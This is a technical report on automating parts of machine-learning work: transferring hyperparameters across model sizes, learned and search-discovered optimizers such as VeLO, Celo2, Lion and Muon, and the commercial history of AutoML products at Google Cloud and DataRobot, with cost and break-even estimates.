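Vizier offers a partial solution by learning from past searches on similar problems. Golovin and colleagues tested this with 30 searches in a row, each tuning ten settings in just six trials. By the end, the gap between Vizier's best result and the optimum was 37% of the gap for random search. This approach suits a company that retrains much the same advertising model every year. It is less suitable for a language model ten times larger than the last one, because the best settings change with size.

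### Tuning a small model and copying the settings

With ordinary training methods, the obvious shortcut of tuning a small model and using the same settings for a large one often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple image network changed by a factor of about ten as its layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units. In their language experiments, copying the settings directly made training break down.

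The problem comes from how signals add up in a wide network. Each output is the sum of signals from every unit in the previous layer. At the start of training, the signals are random and mostly cancel out, so the sum grows only with the square root of the width. A training step changes the signals in a coordinated way, so the changes add up without cancelling. At the same learning rate, a layer 16 times as wide can therefore change the output 16 times as much per step.

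Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve this. The word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input, change at the same speed whatever the network's width. With a much lower learning rate, they would barely learn.

*Tensor Programs V* instead gives each type of layer its own rule. For the Adam optimizer, the learning rates are:

$$\eta_{\text{input}} = \eta, \qquad \eta_{\text{hidden}} = \eta_{\text{output}} = \eta \cdot \frac{n_0}{n}$$

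Here $n_0$ is the width of the small model, $n$ is the width of the large one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate that worked best for the small model. The method also starts the output weights at smaller values and rescales part of the attention layers. With these changes, widening the model barely changes the best $\eta$. The procedure, called μTransfer, is to build both models this way, tune the small one and copy its settings to the large one.

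The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model had about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, one sixteenth of the large model's, so the large model's hidden layers got a learning rate one sixteenth as high. Tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as a published GPT-3 model twice its size.

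The researchers acknowledge two flaws in that comparison. They gave the baseline model a different type of attention by mistake, and they trained the μTransfer model with more precise arithmetic because training kept breaking down otherwise. Some of the gain may therefore come from these differences rather than the settings.

A test on BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, is more convincing. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, and this search took about as much computing as training BERT-large once. With the best settings from the search, BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with well-tuned published settings.

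The gain over good hand-tuning can also be zero. Across 25 repeats of the whole search on a small German-to-English translation task, the median score was 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model with the same amount of computing. The default settings of a popular software package, which people had presumably tuned heavily, scored 35.40.

μTransfer doesn't work for every setting. Those that prevent a model from memorising its data, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. The theory also covers only width. Copying settings to a deeper network or a longer training run worked in most experiments, but without a proof that it should.

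### Fitting a formula to many small runs

Some companies have fitted formulas to experimental results instead. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published one in 2024 that sets the learning rate $\eta$ and the batch size $B$ from the total amount of computing $C$:

$$\eta \approx 0.3\, C^{-0.125}, \qquad B \approx 0.29\, C^{0.327}$$

According to DeepSeek's formula, the learning rate should fall by about 25% and the batch size should roughly double when training uses ten times as much computing. But the formula gives the same settings for a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less, if both use the same amount of computing.

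Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, separated these two factors. Several of them work at StepFun, another Chinese AI company, and they call their formula the Step Law:

$$\eta = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\, D^{0.571}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding word embeddings, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $B$ is the batch size in tokens. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Doubling the model's size lowers the learning rate by 39%, while doubling the data raises it by 24%.

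To find these numbers, Li and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data, with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each. They then fitted the formula to the best settings. In total, they trained 3,700 models and used nearly a million GPU-hours, which they value at over $1 million.

They set aside one combination of model size and data, a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, as a test. They trained 120 models of this size with different settings to find the lowest loss, then checked how close each formula came to it. Besides DeepSeek's, they tested earlier formulas from OpenAI, Microsoft and a team led by Tomer Porian.

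| Formula | What sets the learning rate | Loss above the best found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Model size | 0.95% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Model size and data | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | Total computing | 0.93% |
| Porian, 2024 | Model size | 0.37% |
| Step Law, 2025 | Model size and data | 0.09% |

The Step Law also came within 0.25% of the best loss on three other data mixtures, including one that was mostly code. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it came within 0.5%. Small errors in the settings do little harm because the loss hardly changes near the optimum.

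The comparison probably favours the Step Law. Li and colleagues ended every run with the same very low learning rate, whereas most of the earlier formulas assumed a final rate proportional to the peak. The final rate affects which peak rate is best. The test model is also tiny compared with the leading language models, so a company applying the formula to one of them is extrapolating a long way.

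Even so, the gap between 0.93% and 0.09% could be worth a lot of money. If each doubling of computing lowers the loss by about 3.5%, roughly as OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied, closing the gap would lower the loss as much as using about 17% more computing. A company that would otherwise have used DeepSeek's formula could save $1 million on about $7 million of training. But StepFun's rivals can get the same saving for free, because its formula is public.

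### Successful automation, or human theory in its place?

μTransfer looks like a case of theory replacing search. *Tensor Programs V* is the fifth paper in a series on the mathematics of very wide networks, and it argues that only one way of scaling the layers allows settings to carry over between widths. A tuner that adjusts one learning rate for the whole network could never have found this, since its search space doesn't include separate rules for each layer. Once people understood why the best setting moved, they no longer had to search for it at full size.

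μTransfer still needs a search on the small model. *Tensor Programs V* notes that Bayesian optimisation and similar methods could run this search, and that the researchers used simpler searches only for scientific reasons. On this view, automated tuning has moved to smaller models, where it can try hundreds of settings for less than the cost of one large run.

The Step Law is based much less on theory. Li and colleagues found the formula by brute force and acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for it. People still had to turn the 3,700 results into something useful by choosing which settings to study, guessing that the best values would follow a power law, and deciding which variables to include.

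In both methods, software can run and score the small experiments, while people work out how the results change with scale. Working out the effect of scale matters more for a large model, and none of the tuners described here does this. So automated tuning succeeded at the narrow task it was built for, but human insight made its results useful for the most expensive models.

The cost of full-size trials explains this change better than a lack of interest in good settings does. StepFun spent nearly a million GPU-hours on settings, so it presumably considered them important.

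Companies may never finish fitting such rules. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) describes μTransfer's scaling and the Step Law as complementary, since μTransfer covers width and the Step Law adds the amount of data. But it warns that the best learning rate depends directly on the optimizer and on how the rate changes during training. StepFun fitted its formula with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so a company that switches optimizers may have to run the small experiments again, with a classical tuner or a language-model agent choosing the settings.

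## Learned optimizers and optimizers found by search

Hyperparameter tuning adjusts the settings of an optimizer such as Adam but not its formula. Researchers have tried to automate the formula too, either by training a small neural network to do the optimizer's job or by searching for a better formula. A faster optimizer could save a lot of money because it would reduce the cost of all of pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. Pretraining made up over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025).

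### A network in place of a formula

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, changes each weight $w$ by this amount at every step:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} \;-\; \eta\lambda w$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are Adam's running averages of the weight's past gradients and of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. People chose each part of this formula. A typical learned optimizer uses something like this instead:

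$$\Delta w = -c_1\, d\, e^{c_2 s}, \qquad (d, s) = f_\phi(g, m, v, w, \ldots)$$

The function $f_\phi$ is a small neural network with its own weights, $\phi$. It takes in the current gradient $g$ and other statistics, and produces a direction $d$ and a size $s$ for the change. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are usually 0.001. The same network runs separately for every weight in the model, so it can train models of any size.

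Meta-training finds $\phi$ by repeating four steps:

1. The program picks a training task, such as a small image classifier.
2. The current version of the optimizer trains that classifier for some number of steps.
3. The program scores the optimizer by the classifier's loss, either at the end or averaged over the run.
4. The program changes $\phi$ to improve the score.

Step 4 is difficult because each update affects all the later ones. Suppose every training step increases a small change in the classifier's weights by 1%. After 2,000 steps, the change is over 400 million times as large. If every step shrinks it by 1% instead, almost nothing is left. Gradients computed through the whole run therefore tend to explode or vanish.

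Many researchers use evolution strategies to avoid this problem. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to $\phi$, trains one model with $\phi+\epsilon$ and another with $\phi-\epsilon$, and compares their losses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big[L(\phi+\epsilon) - L(\phi-\epsilon)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. A single pair gives a very unreliable estimate, so the program averages over many pairs, each of which needs two training runs. Shorter runs need less computing, but they favour optimizers that make quick early progress and do badly later.

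### From 100 steps to optimizers that train each other

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), mostly at Google DeepMind, revived the idea in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. They used Adam to meta-train an optimizer on 100-step training runs of a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. The learned optimizer clearly beat Adam and three other standard optimizers on this task, and it stayed ahead when the runs continued to 200 steps and when the network had twice as many units. But it failed when the researchers changed the network's activation function. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the loss also rose dramatically in much longer runs.

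A later learned optimizer, described in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), was meta-trained to reduce training loss. It did so faster than existing methods, but the resulting models did poorly on new data. Meta-training it to reduce validation loss instead largely fixed this.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) at Google meta-trained a learned optimizer on about 6,000 tasks. On average, it did slightly better than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. It did slightly worse when training a network on downsized ImageNet images, and it needed more than five times as much memory per weight as Adam.

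They then used this optimizer to meta-train new learned optimizers, a job unlike any of the 6,000 tasks it was trained on. For the first 10,000 steps, the new optimizers improved about as quickly as those trained using Adam with hand-tuned settings. After that, their performance got worse.

*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, by Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), removed Adam from the process. They started with ten random learned optimizers and had them train each other. About every three hours, a program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores, for a total of 120 million core-hours.

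At first, the optimizers learned slowly or became unstable. As they improved, they got better at training each other, and progress sped up. They eventually beat Adam, whose learning rate was tuned for each task, at least on the tasks used in meta-training.

This is the closest AutoML came to recursive self-improvement, since a better optimizer sped up the search for the next one. But the loop covered only a small part of AI research, because people had fixed the network's design, the tasks and the score in advance. The paper also doesn't compare the process with ordinary meta-training by Adam, so it doesn't establish that the loop saved any computing.

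### VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months

Much the same team then tried to make a learned optimizer that anyone could use. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) describe the result in *VeLO* ("versatile learned optimizer"). Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months, a hundred times the compute used for their 2020 optimizer. It ran for about four weeks on up to 4,000 chips around the world.

Most of these were idle chips that Google had designed for inference, so the real cost was probably well below the rental price. They were also poorly suited to the work, because the tasks were so small that they used less than 10% of the chips' capacity for matrix arithmetic. The team could do only one full-scale run and changed its settings by hand along the way. For example, when VeLO did badly in long training runs, they raised the maximum length in meta-training from 20,000 steps to 200,000. They describe the process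 as ad hoc and hard to replicate.

In VeLO, a larger network takes in each block of the model's weights, the training loss and how much of the run is left. It then generates the tiny network that updates the individual weights in that block. This lets VeLO set its own learning-rate schedule, so the user only has to supply the number of training steps.

The team tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip. VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them. On about half, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss, and on 14% it would have needed more than 16 times as many. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 configurations of NAdamW, a variant of AdamW.

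These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, and the Adam baseline had no learning-rate schedule. The paper's appendix uses a stronger baseline with schedules and adds harder tasks, for a total of 109. In that comparison, VeLO's median speed-up is 2.2x. On the 5% of tasks where VeLO did worst, the baseline reached VeLO's final loss in at most about a fiftieth of the time.

VeLO did worse on models with more than about 500 million parameters. It fell behind a carefully tuned Adam on an image model with 650 million. The largest test was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. Training was unstable, and after the same number of steps VeLO had a higher loss than Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer, even though Adafactor was untuned and used only a quarter as much data per step. Very few of VeLO's meta-training tasks were even 5% as large as a 500-million-parameter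 model.

VeLO also had trouble continuing from a partly trained model. When it took over from Adam, the loss immediately shot up. This is a serious drawback for companies, which routinely fine-tune models they have already trained.

Metz and colleagues also tried to repeat VeLO's meta-training using VeLO itself instead of Adam. With about 4,000 machines, the new optimizer improved at first but became unstable after 500 steps. VeLO successfully trained the simpler 2020 design, but the team still concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

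### Retesting VeLO

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), most of them at the University of Edinburgh, retested these claims in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, all with default settings, on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying ImageNet pictures and predicting molecular properties. For each task, they set a target score and a time limit and recorded which optimizers reached the target in time.

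| Optimizer | Training targets reached, out of 4 | Validation targets reached, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 2 |
| NAdam | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, two versions | 0 | 0 |
| VeLO | 1 | 3 |

Adam was much better than VeLO at reducing training loss, even though VeLO was meta-trained to reduce it. On the molecule task, where VeLO did reach the training target, it took 42% longer than Adam. VeLO's steps were also slower on some tasks, such as the advertising model, where each step took about 39% longer than NAdamW's.

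VeLO also has a setting that needs tuning, the number of steps it expects to run. When this was set to the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertisements. At 75% of that number, the results were reversed.

The validation results are better for VeLO than the paper's conclusion suggests. Rezk and colleagues attribute them to VeLO overfitting the training data less, which helped on new data. A user who cares about new data would still benefit, but there are other ways to prevent overfitting that don't require a new optimizer. The retest covers only four tasks, so it can't rule out large speed-ups on small models like those in VeLO's own tests. But it is good evidence that those speed-ups don't carry over to standard workloads.

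### Cheaper successors

Later researchers mostly tried to get more out of a small amount of meta-training. μLO (2024) used the scaling rules from *Tensor Programs V* so that a learned optimizer would work on wider networks than those in its meta-training. Celo (2025) needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. The PyLO library made learned optimizers available in PyTorch, a popular framework for AI research.

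In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) reduced meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They argue that Celo failed on large models because it learned the learning-rate schedule as well as the update. Celo2 learns only the update, rescales it to a standard size, and leaves the learning rate to the user. It trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, and beat AdamW and VeLO.

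Celo2 also processes its updates with a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Muon applies the step to an average of past gradients, while Celo2 applies it to the output of its learned network. With the rest of the two optimizers matched, comparing them shows what the network adds. A model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.3559 with Celo2 and 3.3564 with Muon, so the network performed about the same as a simple average.

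*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of long runs. Small errors in the updates add up, so training usually goes wrong late in a run. But ordinary meta-training restarts every run from random weights and spends much of its time on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. The paper's method, ELO, often restarts from a saved point just before the loss stopped falling. To keep this stable, the learned optimizer begins by imitating a hand-designed one and gradually takes over.

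ELO takes less than seven hours on one H100 chip. When applied to Celo2, it beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reduced the meta-training of a learned optimizer to 0.87 GPU-hours. One search for good AdamW settings on a small image model, by comparison, took 7.52 GPU-hours. The learned optimizer also matched Adam on BERT-Base, a language model with 85 million parameters in its main layers, though Adam still updated the input and output layers.

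### Searching for a formula

A learned optimizer takes extra memory and is hard to understand, but a search can produce a short formula that engineers can read and copy in a few lines of code. In 2017, Irwan Bello, Barret Zoph and others at Google used reinforcement learning to assemble new update rules, much as Zoph and Le had done for architectures. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2020, searched for a whole learning algorithm made of basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, which was remarkable given how little the search started with, but companies already had that method and so gained little from the result.

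In 2023 a Google team that included Real and Le used program search to find Lion, a new optimizer. Leaving out weight decay, its rule is:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta m + (1-\beta)\, g\big)$$

Lion uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. It stores one running average for each weight, while AdamW stores two. For a model with a billion parameters, that saves about 4 gigabytes of memory at 32-bit precision. Google has reported using Lion in production, which makes it the clearest commercial success for automated optimizer design.

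Lion's inventors also claimed that it outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks. When Wen and colleagues tested it on language models, it was about as fast as AdamW, sometimes slightly better and at worst 5% slower, and it fell further behind as models got larger. Its main benefit for language models is therefore that it saves memory.

### Muon and the optimizer retest

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix rather than as separate numbers. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $M$, which mathematicians can break down into independent directions with different strengths, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. Muon then makes all the strengths roughly equal:

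$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \operatorname{NS}(M) \approx -\eta\, U V^\top$$

$\operatorname{NS}$ is the Newton–Schulz method, which approximates this result using only a few matrix multiplications. If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, all three end up near 1. The model can then learn from weak but useful signals that a few strong ones would otherwise drown out.

Muon's supporters claimed that it could train language models twice as fast as AdamW. To check claims like this, Wen and colleagues tested 11 optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. They then calculated how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

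The best optimizers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on ten tests of language ability, and those trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%. Wen and colleagues also found that many papers had compared their optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made training a small model up to twice as fast, a bigger gain than any new optimizer achieved.

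They measured speed by the amount of data, which leaves out the time that Muon's matrix multiplications add to each step, up to 10% even in a good implementation. At 1.2 billion parameters, that could cancel most of the gain. They project that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, nevertheless used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a far larger model. In 2025 Wen and colleagues called this a notable exception, as other large models still used AdamW. They tested nothing above 1.2 billion parameters, so their projection may be wrong for models the size of Kimi K2. Moonshot's choice also suggests that companies want better optimizers, since the company was willing to risk a very large training run on a human-designed optimizer within about a year of its invention.

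### How much training pays for the meta-training?

In the earlier net-return formula, a tool breaks even when the saving $g \cdot D$ equals its cost $K$, leaving staff aside. An optimizer that is $s$ times as fast saves a fraction $g = 1 - 1/s$ of the computing, so the break-even amount of training is:

$$D = \frac{K}{1 - 1/s}$$

| Speed-up | Computing saved | Training needed to repay VeLO | Training needed to repay Celo2 |
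|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 44,000 TPU-months | 50 GPU-hours |
| 1.4 | 29% | 14,000 TPU-months | 16 GPU-hours |
| 2 | 50% | 8,000 TPU-months | 9 GPU-hours |
| 4 | 75% | 5,300 TPU-months | 6 GPU-hours |

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that VeLO's meta-training used about ten times as much computing as training GPT-3. VeLO would therefore break even after about 13 training runs the size of GPT-3's with a speed-up of 4, or 110 with a speed-up of 1.1.

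But VeLO works badly on models that large, so it would have to recoup the computing used to train it by speeding up the training of small ones. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10,000 times as much computing as training a 500-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. VeLO would need about 140,000 of these smaller runs to break even at a speed-up of 4, and over a million at 1.1. Google could conceivably do that many, since its tuning service has handled more than 70 million objectives, though most of those probably involved much less computing.

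VeLO could also save money by making tuning unnecessary. If a team would otherwise try 15 learning rates with Adam, and VeLO did as well in one run, the team would save 14 of the 15 runs. VeLO would then break even after replacing about 4,300 TPU-months of such Adam runs. The retest makes this saving doubtful too, because Adam did well with its default settings and VeLO needed the right step count. If VeLO is no faster than Adam and needs just as much tuning, it will never break even.

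The newer optimizers cost almost nothing to meta-train, so the cost of running them matters more. In its inventors' tests, each Celo2 step took about 1.3 times as long as an Adam step, so Celo2 has to reach the same loss in about 23% fewer steps to match Adam's training time.

The greater expense is finding out whether an optimizer works at full size. Suppose a company plans a $100 million training run and expects a new optimizer to be 1.1 times as fast, which would save $9 million. If a failure would waste the whole run, using the new optimizer is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. In practice, engineers would probably notice the problem early and go back to AdamW, so the company could accept a higher risk. But a learned optimizer has to outperform Muon to be worth that risk, and the best one was still behind Muon at 1.3 billion parameters.

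## AutoML sold to customers

Google and several start-ups sold AutoML to other companies. Those sales are a test of what automation is worth, separate from whether a lab will risk its own training run on a new optimizer. Google opened its service, Cloud AutoML, on 17 January 2018, according to Vanian (2018) in Fortune.

The first product sorted images, and Google named three early users in its announcement. Disney was tagging merchandise by character and colour so that shoppers could search its online store. The Zoological Society of London wanted to identify the animals in millions of camera-trap photos. Urban Outfitters was still evaluating the service as a way to label patterns and necklines. All three needed a classifier for their own pictures and weren't trying to advance AI research.

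### From labelled photos to a working model

Google Cloud's *AutoML beginner's guide* uses the example of an architectural preservation board with hundreds of thousands of photos of houses. An intern has labelled a few hundred by building style, and the board wants software to label the rest. The work has five steps:

1. The board chooses the categories and labels at least 100 photos of each. Google recommends 1,000.
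2. The service trains on 80% of the photos and reserves 10% for validation and 10% for a final test.
3. The service trains a model and uses the validation photos to tune it.
4. The board examines the model's mistakes on the test photos and decides how confident the model must be before it applies a label.
5. The service puts the model online, where the board's software can send it new photos.

Customers still prepare the data, which is the step that most often goes wrong. Suppose a shop wants to predict which visitors will subscribe next month, and its training data includes a column of later subscription payments. The model will do very well in testing but fail in use, because visitors won't have made those payments yet when it has to predict. Google Cloud advises customers whose model behaves strangely to check their data first.

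In the launch announcement, Google credited the service's accuracy to architecture search and transfer learning. In transfer learning, training starts from the weights of a network already trained on a large set of other images, so a few hundred new photos can be enough. The two techniques are hard to combine because a newly designed network has no trained weights to start from, and a few hundred photos are too few to train it well from scratch. So a small customer was probably paying mostly for access to a network that Google had already designed and trained. Google could have found that network by search, but it needed to search only once for all its customers.

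The preservation board wants to apply existing methods to its houses, which is very different from a lab automating its own research to find better methods.

### Closures at Google Cloud

Google soon added AutoML products for text, tables and video. In May 2021 it launched Vertex AI, which brought its model-building services together. The press release (Google Cloud, 2021) said that very few models reached production, and it hardly mentioned designing them. Andrew Moore, who ran the company's cloud AI business, spoke of getting customers out of "pilot purgatory". Most of the new features helped customers deploy models, monitor them and track experiments, though Google also included its internal tuning service, Vizier.

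Google then closed its AutoML products in two waves, which Google Cloud lists with their dates:

| Product | Notice | Shutdown | Where Google sent customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AutoML Tables | 23 January 2023 | 24 July 2024 | Vertex AI |
| Original AutoML Vision and Video Intelligence | 23 January 2023 | 31 July 2024 | Vertex AI |
| Original AutoML Natural Language | 31 July 2023 | 7 August 2024 | Vertex AI |
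| AutoML Video in Vertex AI | 31 July 2024 | 31 July 2025 | Gemini |
| AutoML Text in Vertex AI | 15 September 2024 | 15 June 2025 | Gemini |

Vertex AI offered the same functions as the services that closed in 2024, so the closures are not evidence that customers had lost interest. But in 2025, Google replaced AutoML for text and video with Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models.

At least one customer would have preferred no change. In a post on Google Cloud's forum, *AutoML to Vertex Migration Fail*, the operator of a job board says its AutoML model sorted postings into fields such as marketing and finance for four years without trouble, until Google made the company move to Vertex AI.

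Google still sells AutoML for images and tables. It renamed the product in April 2026, when Vertex AI became the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* contain no retirement notice for it up to late October. The version for tables accepts several terabytes of data and up to 1,000 columns. Architecture search, the technique that made AutoML famous, is now optional in the product. According to Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflows on Agent Platform*, customers can limit the search or skip it, which shortens training and makes the results more stable.

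### Architecture search for $12,680

Google also sells architecture search as a separate service, which it renamed but did not retire in 2026. This service is much closer to what a lab does. Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search* warns that customers can't expect a good result from supplying data alone. They also need an in-house team that knows which parts of a network are worth varying, and they should first try conventional methods such as hyperparameter tuning. Google advises against the service for anyone with little training data, which rules out most customers of the beginners' product.

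A typical search tries about 2,000 designs, each on a proxy task, then trains the best ten in full. Google Cloud estimates the cost for an average customer at $12,680:

- $7,400 for the search
- $2,400 for training the ten finalists
- $2,880 for designing the proxy task

Roughly reproducing MnasNet, Google's phone network from 2018, costs about $23,000 and takes over a month on 20 to 40 chips.

A $12,680 search is inexpensive for the right customer. Google Cloud estimates that a search can save about six months of engineering time, which would cost several times as much in salary. If the new network cut serving costs by a quarter, the search would also pay for itself, excluding staff costs, on any model that costs more than about $51,000 to serve over its life. The price therefore probably isn't what deters customers. A bigger obstacle is that customers need both a large serving bill and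 a team of specialists, and companies with both can often run their own searches with free software.

Google doesn't publish sales figures for the service but doesn't seem to be investing much in it. The cost estimates assume NVIDIA's T4, a chip from 2018. The ready-made search spaces cover only vision, and the successes that Google cites, such as NASNet and EfficientNet, date from 2019 or earlier.

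### DataRobot's $6.3 billion valuation

DataRobot, a Boston company founded in 2012, made AutoML its main business. In November 2020 it raised $270 million at a valuation of over $2.7 billion, in what DataRobot (2020) called a "pre-IPO" round. Eight months later, it raised another $300 million, and DataRobot (2021) put its value at $6.3 billion, more than double the earlier valuation.

Those investors were paying for more than automated model design. BigDATAwire's *DataRobot Nabs $300M, Algorithmia* (2021) describes a platform that also deployed, maintained and retrained models. Alongside the 2021 funding, DataRobot announced that it was buying Algorithmia, which specialised in running models after they were built. Google had expanded in the same direction with Vertex AI two months earlier.

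Growth then slowed. DataRobot laid off staff in 2022 and replaced its chief executive. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates in its profile *DataRobot* that annual recurring revenue reached $225 million at the end of 2023, up 13% in a year. The 2021 valuation of $6.3 billion was 28 times that revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect much faster growth. Sacra dates the last valuation to July 2021, so the figure doesn't show what the company is worth now.

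The layoffs came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so competition from chatbots can't explain them. But many technology companies cut jobs that year as funding became scarce, so the layoffs are weak evidence of a problem with AutoML itself.

The revenue is better evidence of demand. DataRobot had over 1,000 customers in 2024, according to Sacra, and its revenue works out at roughly $200,000 a year from each. Organisations don't keep paying that much for something they consider useless, though we can't tell from the total how much they would pay for the automated design alone. DataRobot has since added tools for building language-model agents.

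Other vendors changed course. In 2020, Intel bought SigOpt, a start-up that sold hyperparameter tuning. H2O.ai, which offers a free AutoML library and a more advanced paid product, also moved into language models.

### What machine-learning teams actually used

Surveys can also cover companies that use free software, which sales figures leave out. *AutoML Adoption in ML Software* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of how far development teams had automated the choice of model and its hyperparameters. Of 307 respondents, 8% had adopted such automation completely, 26% mostly, 35% partially and 31% not at all.

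Research labs used AutoML most, closely followed by technology companies. Other businesses and government bodies used it considerably less. Teams with more than two years of machine learning experience also used it more than most newer teams. This is nearly the reverse of what Google promised in 2018, when it presented AutoML as a way for companies without experts to catch up.

A second survey, with 67 responses, covered more kinds of automation. Only about 20% of these teams had no automation for choosing and tuning models. Automated configuration of a model's structure, which includes architecture search, was clearly less common.

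The surveys have a large gap in their coverage of paying customers. Only 57 respondents to the first survey came from companies outside the technology industry, which are the main market for a product like Cloud AutoML. The questions were also about techniques, so a researcher running a free tuning library and a retailer paying Google both count as adopters.

To find out why teams hold back, van der Blom and colleagues interviewed two practitioners. One, at a European technology company, thought a full architecture search would be too expensive, and said there was little reason to spend time on further gains because customers wanted their product soon and ordinary machine learning was often enough of an improvement for them. The other, an academic, found it hard to know how long to let an AutoML tool run, or why it had failed when it did. Experienced teams can make these judgements more easily,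 which may help explain why they used AutoML more. But two interviews can't establish how common these reasons are.

Van der Blom and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Doris Lee and colleagues, who found AutoML in fewer than 2% of the workflows on OpenML, a site where researchers share experiments. This figure covers only what researchers chose to publish on one site, and companies may behave differently.

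### Unwanted, or overtaken?

One explanation for the closures at Google is that customers never much valued automated model design. The studies partly support this, because they predate ChatGPT and already found that many teams used AutoML only in part or not at all. The European interviewee's customers were satisfied with ordinary models. For a business that has never used machine learning, a first working classifier is worth far more than another percentage point of accuracy.

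The other explanation is that customers did value the result, and language models provided it for less. Google Cloud told users of AutoML Text that Gemini was "generally cheaper" for equivalent tasks and understood language better. Gemini can also eliminate most of the labelling, which is often the most tedious part of the work and which AutoML had left to the customer. The job board could describe its categories in a prompt and ask which one fits each posting, without first collecting hundreds of examples.

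Google's commercial interest in moving customers to Gemini is a reason to treat its comparison with some caution. Google Cloud acknowledges one drawback of the replacement, which is that Gemini lacks the confidence score AutoML Text attached to each answer. A company that used those scores to send doubtful cases to a person had to find another way to identify them.

The pattern of closures still favours the second explanation, at least for text. Google closed the text and video products, where Gemini could do the job, and kept the one for tables, where a language model is a less obvious substitute. If customers had not wanted automation, Google would have had as much reason to close AutoML for tables. Images fit this pattern less well because Gemini can classify them too, though a small dedicated classifier may still be cheaper for a customer with millions of photos.

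AutoML for tables is also thriving outside Google. Amazon maintains AutoGluon, a free library that trains many kinds of model on a table and combines their predictions. It relies more on combining models than on searching for the best settings for any one model.

TabPFN, a network that began at the University of Freiburg, goes further. Its developers trained it in advance on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a small table with known answers and some new rows, and it predicts the missing answers in a single pass, with no search and no training on the user's data. For small tables, one expensive training run replaces a separate search for each customer, roughly as Gemini's did for text.

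### From a customer's bill to a lab's

Even perfect sales figures would be a poor measure of how much a lab could gain by automating its own research. A 2% saving is worth $200 million to a company with a $10 billion computing bill, but only $10 to a retailer that spends $500 on training a classifier. A lab can therefore have a very strong incentive to automate its research even if demand from retailers is weak.

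Strong demand would not prove much about labs either. Google earns money from the computing its cloud customers use, so it can profit from selling a search that takes thousands of chip-hours even if that search would be a bad use of its own chips.

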